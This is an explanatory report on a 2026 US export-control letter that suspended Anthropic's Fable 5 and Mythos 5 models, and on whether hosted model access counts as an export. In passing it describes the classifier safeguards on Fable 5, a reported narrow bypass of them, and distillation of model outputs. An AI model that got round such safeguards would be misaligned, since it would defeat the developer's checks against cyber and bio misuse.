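# Staged Access to Frontier AI Models Under US Export Directives

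## The models, the release tiers and the basics of export control

On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, to obtain a license before any foreign person used two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce acted under export control, the body of law that governs what American companies may send abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore switched off both models that night for all customers, including Americans.

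Fable 5, a public product with heavy safeguards, went offline, as did Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model. Claude Mythos Preview, an older restricted model that Anthropic had called too dangerous for the general public, remained available because, the company announced, the order did not affect its other models. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) had put the number of organizations with access to Mythos Preview at about 200. Fewer may have been using it on June 12, since about 150 of them had been invited only on June 2 and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

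Access to the two newer models returned in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether. Over the same weeks OpenAI, a rival American developer, held back its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. With no settled procedure, government and companies were negotiating access to the most capable models, usually called frontier models, "case-by-case, in real time" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

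### The three models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, together with Project Glasswing, a program that gives the model to organizations defending widely used software. The same day, Amazon Web Services (AWS) made the model available to participants as a "gated research preview", according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

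Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose skill with code makes it unusually good at finding security flaws and writing programs that exploit them. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Maintainers have since patched both. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2.

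Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on June 9. Both run on the same model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let anyone who holds them run a copy. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that the two differ only in their safeguards and that this is why they have separate names.

The main safeguard on Fable 5 is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor the conversation for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (harvesting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor). When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user receives a notice of the switch. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no switch, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic turned off Mythos 5's cybersecurity classifiers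 for Glasswing partners. It also planned a version for biologists, with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cybersecurity ones on. The launch post lists that version under Fable 5 in one paragraph and under Mythos 5 in another.

Because the two models share weights, a complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would give a member of the public something close to Mythos 5. This helps explain why a concern about the public model could lead to both being taken offline. The government had heard of a bypass, though Anthropic maintains that it was narrow and did not give that level of access.

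Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, by contrast, are different models. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 an "upgrade" to Mythos Preview and told existing users that they would find it comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases. It also costs 60% less, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. Anyone with access to Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5 from June 9.

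Press and legal accounts write plain "Mythos" for both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. In Bloomberg's June 2 headline the name refers to Mythos Preview, while in Axios's late June headline it refers to Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter contains both a long form and a short one. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes it as naming the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", while a passage reprinted by News Times (2026) has only "the Mythos or Fable models". The short form is probably shorthand for the long one, and Anthropic acted on that reading when it left Mythos Preview running.

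### Why developers release in tiers

A general release makes a model available to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms, while a restricted preview goes only to organizations the developer has chosen in advance. Anthropic has used both because the most worrying skills of these models are dual use. A hospital's security team and an extortionist may both ask a model to find the weak point in a piece of software, and the developer often can't tell from the text alone which of them is asking. The developer can limit harm by filtering requests, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, or by choosing who gets access, as it does with Mythos 5.

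Choosing who gets the model first also gives defenders time. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. If so, defenders with early access can repair their software before attackers have a comparable model. Repairing flaws takes longer than finding them, and Anthropic now describes checking, reporting and patching them as the bottleneck.

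This approach disadvantages everyone outside the chosen group. Anthropic picked partners whose failure would hurt the most people, and for most of them it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The June expansion added power, water and healthcare organizations in more than 15 countries. But Anthropic also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need tools this strong, and a program of 200 reaches only a small fraction of them.

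Filtering also has drawbacks, as the release of Fable 5 showed. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On June 9, it released Fable 5 with safeguards it described as "now robust enough for a general release". The most likely explanation for this change within a week is that Anthropic traded precision for strength. It had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it acknowledged that the ones it released were stricter than ideal. They blocked some harmless requests and, for the time being, sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. Anthropic said it chose this to release Fable 5 sooner.

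Staged access depends on hosted access, which lets customers use a model without holding its weights. The model runs on servers operated by Anthropic or a cloud company, and customers send in text and get text back. The provider can therefore run the same weights with classifiers on for the public and off for a water utility, monitor traffic for attacks, and change the arrangement at any time. For models of this class, Anthropic keeps all traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days so that it can trace attempts to get around the safeguards. Hosted access also explains how two models could become unavailable worldwide in one evening, since a company cannot recall weights it has handed out.

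Some staging is meant to manage demand rather than danger. Anthropic expected more demand for Fable 5 than its computers could serve, so it planned to include the model in subscription plans only until June 22 and charge for it separately afterwards. The tiers also keep changing. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for models with fewer blocks, into three levels of access and began moving Glasswing members into one of them.

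### Export control from the beginning

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the US export controls on civilian goods and know-how that also have military uses. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose statutory basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

The rules apply to items, which BIS defines as commodities, software or technology. "Technology" is narrower here than in everyday speech. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* describe it as information needed to develop, produce or use something, so a machine tool is a commodity and the instructions for building one are technology.

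Nearly everything located in the United States, and nearly everything of US origin wherever it is, is "subject to the EAR", with exclusions such as published information. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, states that being subject to the regulations does not in itself mean an item needs a license. A license is permission from BIS for a particular export or other regulated activity. A company needs one only where another part of the rules requires it, usually because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. Even then, a license exception may apply, which is a standing permission that a company can rely on without applying if it meets the conditions.

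Suppose a company in Austin, Texas, designs a chip sensitive enough that BIS requires a license to send the design to India. If the company emails the design files to its office in Bangalore, that is an export, a shipment or transmission out of the United States. If the Bangalore office forwards them to a factory in Malaysia, that is a reexport, from one foreign country to another. If it instead passes them to a different Indian firm, that is an in-country transfer under the EAR, because the files stay in India but have a new end user.

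If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens the same files in the Austin office, the company has exported the design to India under the EAR, even though nothing has left Texas, because it has released controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a deemed export. Letting the engineer inspect the drawings counts as a release if the inspection reveals the technology, and so does talking the engineer through them. The company needs a license only if it would need one to send the design to India.

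A foreign person is any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments, international organizations, and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there. If the engineer in Austin holds a green card, there is no deemed export. If the engineer is an Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of the United Kingdom, BIS treats the release as an export to the United Kingdom, because the most recent citizenship or permanent residency governs. The license requirement may then no longer apply. The EAR do not regulate hiring the engineer, but they do regulate displaying the design on the engineer's screen.

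The same logic applies overseas. If the Bangalore office shows the design to a Malaysian colleague, that is a deemed reexport to Malaysia. Under BIS's *Deemed exports* guidance, the office is responsible for any license the reexport needs, although the EAR exempt some releases to regular employees. Deemed exports cover technology and source code, the text that programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a machine runs.

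In the Austin example, the answer depends on the country at every step. Lutnick's letter of June 12 made the country irrelevant. It was an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for specified transactions. It covered exports, reexports, in-country transfers, deemed exports and deemed reexports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The same requirement applied to access by a Canadian accountant in Chicago, an army officer in Moscow and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

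Commerce has fairly often sent is-informed letters requiring American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment to get licenses for dealings with particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). It calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented and notes that the models had faced no export restrictions before. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that Commerce had never before treated access to a model as an export. Lutnick cited two grounds, a provision of ECRA on emerging technologies and a rule in the EAR on foreign military intelligence.

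### Timeline, June and July 2026

The license requirement lasted 18 days. Lutnick ended it on June 30 with a statement on X, reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The public regained access to Fable 5 a day later.

- June 2: President Trump issues an executive order that sets up voluntary cooperation between government and developers on frontier models.
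- June 2: Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations.
- June 9: Anthropic puts Fable 5 on general release and offers Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- June 12: Lutnick imposes the license requirement, and Anthropic disables both models for all users.
- June 26: Lutnick exempts the approved list and its foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own, for Mythos 5 only.
- June 26: OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request.
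- June 30: Commerce withdraws the controls on both Anthropic models.
- July 1: Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide on its own services, with the outside cloud platforms to follow.
- July 7: The administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, a source tells Axios.
- July 9: OpenAI puts GPT-5.6 on general release, as recorded in Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*.

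## How one letter created a license requirement

What happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 between June 12 and June 30 followed from a private letter from Lutnick to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Commerce did not publish the letter. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters saw a copy on June 15, and Bloomberg published the text a day later. Lawyers could then check the two legal authorities Lutnick had cited. Each supports part of the order, but neither comfortably supports a license requirement for all foreigners.

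### What the letter required

Lutnick named two products rather than a class of models defined by what they can do, so a rival with an equally capable model had no new duty. He also did not explain what kind of item a model is. If he meant technology, the model must help someone make or use another item, and Mayer Brown notes that he did not identify one.

The transactions were the ordinary ones from the Austin example. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, by Cyber Security News, is the most detailed account of the letter and ties the export, reexport and in-country transfer to definitions already in the EAR. The new step was to treat access to a hosted model as one of these transactions. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not control such remote access.

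Lutnick's letter applied the license requirement to any destination worldwide or any foreign person, wherever located. Anthropic described the order as a suspension of access by foreign nationals, which matches only the second category. The first has no exception for Americans, so if using the model from abroad is an export, the letter's wording also required Anthropic to get a license before an American citizen could use Fable 5 in Lisbon.

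Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any of these transactions. BIS grants this type of license to a particular applicant for stated transactions after reviewing the application. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it had deployed its product to hundreds of millions of people. This kind of licensing does not suit a product deployed that widely, though it suits a manufacturer shipping forty machines to a known factory.

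Applicants had to request a license through SNAP-R, the online portal of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and mention the letter in the field for additional information. One of Lutnick's two authorities was the EAR's rule on military intelligence, section 744.22, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which requires BIS to review applications with a presumption of denial. Applicants must also disclose everything they know about the item's military-intelligence use or user, though a hospital in Toronto would have had nothing to disclose. The section allows only one license exception, for certain government dealings, so an ordinary foreign customer could not have relied on one. We don't know whether BIS would have presumed against the hospital, because access came back through Lutnick's decisions to drop the requirement and not through licenses.

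Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. The Justice Department has explained in a court filing that willfully violating a regulation, order or license is a crime under ECRA, and a company that has just received a letter from the Commerce Secretary can hardly claim ignorance. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so keeping the models available to anyone meant risking those penalties.

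The requirement had no end date and would remain in force until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. Lutnick revised it on June 26 and withdrew it on June 30. Diversion, the passing of an item from its stated buyer to someone else, was the ground for both the control and its withdrawal. The statement carried by Fox Business on the withdrawal referred to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented".

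### Why a private letter binds at once

An agency that wants a new rule normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final text. BIS can skip these steps with an is-informed letter because years ago it wrote into its regulations a power to tell an exporter that a particular transaction needs a license.

Under section 744.22(a), for example, a company needs a license if it knows that its item is intended for military intelligence in a listed country. Under paragraph (b), BIS makes that judgment instead. Once BIS informs the company, it needs a license regardless of what it knew before. BIS may inform exporters by specific notice to one of them, by amending the EAR in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), or by a separate notification there. A private notice to one company is therefore as binding on that company as a published amendment would be.

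In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes this kind of letter as a way to avoid the delay of public comment and notes that BIS had used it to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security, several parts of the EAR contain an is-informed power, each for a different danger, and Commerce used the one for weapons of mass destruction to restrict chips and chipmaking equipment. Those letters named counterparties that might be involved in such weapons. They often came before broader public restrictions, so a private notice restricted one seller while BIS prepared a rule for all sellers.

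Lutnick's letter to Anthropic resembles the chip letters in form and speed. But he named no counterparty, and he withdrew the letter after 18 days without turning it into a rule.

### Military intelligence in ten countries

ECRA directs the President to control, among other things, what Americans do in connection with foreign military intelligence services. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added section 744.22 to the EAR to carry out that instruction. Paragraph (b) allows BIS to require a license for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR if it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will go, directly or by diversion, to a military-intelligence end user or end use.

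The section defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard. Its examples come from ten countries (Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela) and include the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A military-intelligence end use is building, operating, maintaining or repairing military items, such as those on the US Munitions List, in support of one of these organizations. Such an organization counts even when it operates outside its own country, so the section covers a GRU office in Vienna but not the Austrian government. BIS also describes the section by its listed countries in its overview of the EAR.

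The letter covered every country, including Austria. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the choice of section odd for this reason, and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A respectable argument for the wider reach rests on the word "diversion". A GRU officer who wants Fable 5 will go through a shell company in a third country or borrow a login from a student in Warsaw. Because a hosted model involves no shipment for customs to open or factory for inspectors to visit, any foreign account might be the conduit. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the finding of a diversion risk some basis in the public record, but it considers a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

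This argument would justify too much. A front company can buy almost anything, so the same reasoning would allow a worldwide license requirement for almost anything, and the list of countries in section 744.22 would no longer limit BIS. The word "specific" would also lose its meaning, since every export of a product to everyone is hard to call a set of specific exports. And Lutnick required no license for Americans at home, even though a login stolen from a user in Denver would be as useful to the GRU as one stolen from a user in Warsaw.

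The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since addressed diversion more precisely. Its November 2026 rule on advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), required licenses for exports to five countries it identified as having a higher than normal risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). It exempted buyers headquartered in the United States if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. Chips are easier to track than logins, and BIS had more time to write this rule than the letter, but the comparison still suggests that a risk of diversion does not by itself call for a worldwide license requirement.

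Section 744.22 probably supports a license requirement for military-intelligence agencies in the listed countries and for customers who might plausibly be fronting for them. Applying it to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own offices is much harder to justify. Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote on June 15, before the text was public, and was judging export control law in general rather than this section.

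### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick's other authority, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, has no such list of countries. It is part of ECRA and appears in the U.S. Code under *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. It directs the Commerce Secretary to control certain technologies and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". That phrase describes an is-informed letter almost exactly and is the government's best textual support.

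But the power extends only to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) sets out how that identification must happen. The President must set up and lead a regular process, with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies as appropriate, to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The process must draw on both public and classified information. It must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how export controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well they would limit its spread to other countries. It must also include a period for public notice and comment.

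In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and notice process, but they cited the wrong paragraph for it, section 4817(b)(2)(B). Paragraph (b)(2) covers the next step, deciding how strictly to control an identified technology, and does not require public comment. Under it, the Secretary may set the level of control "in coordination with" the Secretaries of Defense and State and, as appropriate, other agency heads. He must consider the lists of countries to which the United States restricts exports and the likely end uses and end users. A requirement that treats Canada like Russia is hard to reconcile with that duty.

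So (b)(2) did not require notice and comment before the letter. Subsection (a) may have, depending on what "interim" means. A government lawyer could argue that Congress provided for interim controls because the full process is too slow for some dangers. The power to inform one company would be of little use in an emergency if the technology first had to go through months of consultation.

The statute's wording weighs against the government's reading. It more naturally means that the agencies first identify a technology, and an interim control then applies until Commerce publishes full regulations for it. This reading gives meaning to both "interim" and "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", a phrase the government's reading has to ignore. The government has some room to argue about public comment, since the statute requires the process to "include" a comment period but doesn't say when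 it must happen. Its position on identification is weaker, because nothing public shows that anyone had identified frontier AI models under subsection (a), let alone these two.

The section's history also favors the stricter reading. Congress wrote it in 2018 as an alternative to giving CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, power over some American investments abroad. A note that year from the law firm Akin Gump, *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*, describes the result as a regular-order process among agencies with public notice and comment. The firm's earlier note, *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, advised companies in artificial intelligence and other fields to start preparing their comments. It would be a stretch for Commerce to claim that its 2018 request for public comment gave AI its comment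 period, because the notice proposed no controls and models that find thousands of decades-old security holes did not yet exist. The U.S. Code as of April 2026 records no amendment to the section since 2018.

Subsection (b)(4) sets a further limit that has had little attention. The Secretary may not use this power to control anything described in section 1702(b), a provision of sanctions law that protects "informational materials" such as publications. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this limit as part of sanctions law but not of the EAR. That may be so for the EAR as a whole, but Congress included the limit for controls under section 4817. It is unsettled whether a running model or its answers are informational materials, and a customer has raised the point in a lawsuit against the order.

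An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Cyber Security News makes the narrower claim that Commerce had never used it on a commercially available AI model. Either way, there was no earlier case to show how Commerce interprets the word "identified".

Neither authority makes up for the limits of the other. BIS can act under section 744.22(b) without first identifying a technology, but only against a risk from certain countries' military intelligence. Section 4817(b)(1) is not limited to particular countries, but it requires that the technology has already been identified. It is hard to find a legal basis in either text for a license requirement that covers the Canadian accountant in Chicago.

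### The government's answer

Not every export lawyer is so skeptical. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for the government: export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a persuasive account of what export controls are for, but it does not settle whether Lutnick used the right parts of the export-control system.

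Lutnick's explanation in the letter was short. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Bloomberg, which had a copy of the same letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts are compatible because Lutnick stated the conclusion that section 744.22(b) requires, an unacceptable risk of diversion, but left out the facts behind it.

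The fullest defense came a month later from Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on his budget on July 14. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), opens with the bureau's mission to protect critical American technology, but the members wanted to know about Anthropic. Kessler told them that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said that officials do not necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters as for licenses, and that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications.

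This is a good answer for section 744.22(b), which does not require BIS to consult anyone before it informs an exporter. It does not settle the matter for section 4817, where the interagency work in subsection (a) determines which technologies the section covers. Congress dealt with the review of license applications separately, in paragraph (b)(3). If no agencies met to consider these models, the government would have to show that some earlier process had already identified them, or something that includes them. Kessler's testimony makes the government's reliance on section 4817 look weaker than it did in June.

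Kessler also insisted that the assessment of the models was the government's own. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' guardrails before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the basis was an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS itself had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. That makes some sense, since the licensing office has no particular expertise in jailbreaks. Kessler thus identified who is supposed to judge these risks, but he did not describe the tests or their results.

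Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of through transparent rules that apply equally to all. Kessler called the restrictions a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). But he also told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the President's June 2 executive order. His remark about BIS's tools makes the letter a warning to other developers as well.

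### A published control instead

Mayer Brown suggests a more conventional tool, the code 0Y521 on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalog of controlled items. The code temporarily covers items that BIS wants to control before it has settled on a permanent entry. BIS could identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a control on any model that has them. In June the list had no working entry for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule had added one in January 2025, but BIS never enforced the rule, announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, and formally did so only with the November 2026 chip rule.

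A letter is faster than a rule, though a rule can also take effect quickly. The chip rule was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that BIS filed it for public inspection on November 16 and that it took effect on publication, on November 19. Comments remain open for 60 days from then. If BIS handled a 0Y521 control in the same way, it could also take effect within days of being ready. Drafting it would take longer, because it would need a definition that covers the dangerous models and excludes the rest, and no agreed definition existed in June. If officials believed on June 12 that foreign spies could turn Fable 5 into a weapon that evening, a letter was the only export control tool quick enough.

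Almost everyone is clearly better off when a control is public. Anthropic's customers lost the models on a Friday night and could not read the order until Bloomberg printed it the following Tuesday. Other developers had to guess whether their own models were next. If the control had been in the Federal Register, they could have looked up the threshold and planned around it. A foreign intelligence service can also read the Federal Register, though, and learn what to look for from a precise description of the worrying capability. BIS routinely accepts that risk for chips, whose controlled specifications it publishes.

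The letter and a 0Y521 control differ most in whether they treat developers equally. Lutnick's letter bound one company, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking skills. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, which made people suspect a grudge. A 0Y521 control would apply to any developer whose model met the definition. To write that definition, officials would have had to decide whether it covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was then on general sale and which Anthropic maintained could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5. Because the letter named two products, the government could act without deciding whether GPT-5.5 should also be controlled.

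A published control would not have solved every legal problem. It would fit the weights well, since a person can send them abroad, but most customers never receive the weights, and BIS would still have had to show that using a hosted model counts as an export. If BIS relied on section 4817, the technology would also still have had to be identified before it was controlled, because that requirement applies to published regulations as well as letters. The chip letters suggest a way to act both quickly and fairly, with a private notice for the first days and a public rule for everyone soon after.

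## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Even if Lutnick had chosen the right legal authorities, his license requirement applied to Anthropic's customers only if typing a question into Fable 5 and reading the reply counts as an export.

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to look for mistakes in some code. An order could control the weights on Anthropic's server, the running model that the programmer queries, or the answer on the programmer's screen. The government has a good case for controlling the weights, which the programmer never receives, and a fair case for controlling a small share of the answers. Its case is weakest for the running model, which the letter named and Anthropic switched off.

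The export rules fit hosted models poorly because they were written before such models existed. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the rules assume one party transfers a particular item to another. Anyone with an account can use a hosted model at any time without receiving the model itself.

### The weights

Emailing the file containing Mythos 5's weights to an office in London would clearly be an export under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016). Copying it to a server in Frankfurt so that a cloud company could serve European customers would clearly be one too, even though those customers would never receive the file. BIS exempts technology and software that are encrypted to a set standard when sent, but a server has to decrypt a model to run it.

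The definition of an export is narrower inside the United States because deemed exports exclude object code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic's foreign employees probably receive a release of technology when they work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control.

They are probably right, though one step needs an argument. Weights are numbers that a machine runs. A programmer can't read them as instructions, and they don't describe how to build anything, so they look rather like object code. If a court classed them that way, Anthropic could show them to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco without making a deemed export, but sending them to Canada would still be an export. BIS's one attempt to classify weights favors the government, because in 2025 it gave them the code 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, where E marks technology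 and D marks software.

Winning this point would gain the government little, because a control on weights would not apply to the programmer in Toronto. As Rozenshtein notes, it would fall mainly on Anthropic staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Some of them may be researchers the company needs to repair its safeguards. Over time, he argues, it would make it hard for American developers to hire the foreign talent they depend on.

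### The running model

To restrict a programmer in Toronto or a Canadian accountant in Chicago, Commerce has to treat use of the model as a transfer of the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* makes that difficult. Under the rule, a company releases technology or software when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when the company shares either one in speech or writing. A user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

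BIS considered similar arrangements in three advisory opinions on cloud computing, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, each answering a question from a company. The opinions were still on BIS's website on June 30, 2026, when Mayer Brown described them as widely relied on across the industry.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that the EAR do not cover the service of renting out computing power over the internet, because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. If the provider also sends the user software or unpublished instructions that are subject to the EAR, that part is an export. When a customer exports data produced on the rented machines, BIS does not treat the provider as the exporter. BIS also told the company that providers need not find out their users' nationality, which Anthropic could not check in June 2026.

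The 2009 opinion may not fully apply to Anthropic, because BIS warned that different facts might lead to different duties. In the 2009 case, customers ran their own programs on the provider's computers, and the provider could not see what they were running. Anthropic supplies the program as well as the computer, and it monitors the traffic.

Five years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed a much closer case in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). These were online stores where customers use an application "including all its features and functions" on the seller's server without ever downloading it. BIS found no export of software. The foreign user sends data to the server, which processes it and returns the result. BIS applied this even to foreign government users of certain restricted encryption software, and saw no basis for a license requirement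 as long as the software stayed on a server in the United States. The opinion's description of these storefronts fits hosted access to Fable 5 almost perfectly.

BIS left one gap in its 2014 opinion, writing that "there may be export of technology in this context" without giving an example. A government lawyer would have to rely on that sentence, which supports controlling a model's answers better than controlling access to the model. Exporters at the time read the opinion as good news. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* treats it as completing the explanation of how companies can serve foreign users without export authorization.

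The 2011 opinion concerns a cloud company's staff rather than its customers. The company asked whether it made a deemed export when a foreign network administrator could see controlled technology that customers had stored. BIS decided that it did not, because the company was not an "exporter" of the customers' material. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) criticized this reasoning, since the point of a deemed export is that someone who ships nothing abroad can still make one. The criticism seems fair. In any case, the opinion concerned users' technology, so it does not help Anthropic with foreign engineers who handle Anthropic's own weights.

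Advisory opinions are letters to particular companies, and BIS could say that it never meant them to cover a model that finds vulnerabilities in operating systems. It would be harder for BIS to say this about its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a final rule issued after public comment that contains the current definitions of export and release. BIS explained there that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access to technology or software" is not a release, because such access by definition reveals nothing. Some commenters wanted the text to specify that an inspection must "actually" reveal technology. BIS declined, saying the text was already clear.

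When two other commenters asked whether the EAR control services, BIS answered that they do not control services as such, apart from two provisions. One covers Americans' work on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons, and the other forbids, among other things, servicing an item in connection with a violation. The 2009 opinion had already warned cloud companies about the weapons provision, which applies when a provider knows that its service will directly assist such a program. So a developer that knowingly let a chemical weapons program use its model could break the rules without exporting anything. Lutnick did not rely on that provision, and it would not have supported an order covering every foreigner.

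Under the 2016 rule, a company that gives someone a password, knowing that this will result in a release of controlled technology, needs the same authorization as it would to release the technology itself. Anthropic's customers also log in with a password or key, but this only lets them ask Fable 5 questions, whereas a password to an engineering archive gives direct access to the drawings. The government would still have to show that the model's answers contain controlled technology.

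Under the text of the rules and BIS's own record, running a query is not an export of the model. Commerce can change its interpretation of its rules, but it would have to explain why it abandoned a position it had held since 2009 and left on its website. The letter gave no explanation. A customer challenging the order in court makes much the same argument about release.

### Distillation as a form of transfer

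According to the Harvard essay, Commerce will probably respond that access to a model is as good as possession, because of distillation. A rival laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, without ever seeing its weights. Anthropic is in an awkward position to dispute this, because it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models in this way.

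The government may have been concerned about distillation. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials worried a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos might distill it. Anthropic says nobody in government raised this with the company.

Distillation is a serious policy concern, but the argument that it makes chat access a "release" of a model's weights has several weaknesses. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, giving someone chat access to a model should not count as releasing its weights just because distillation is possible.

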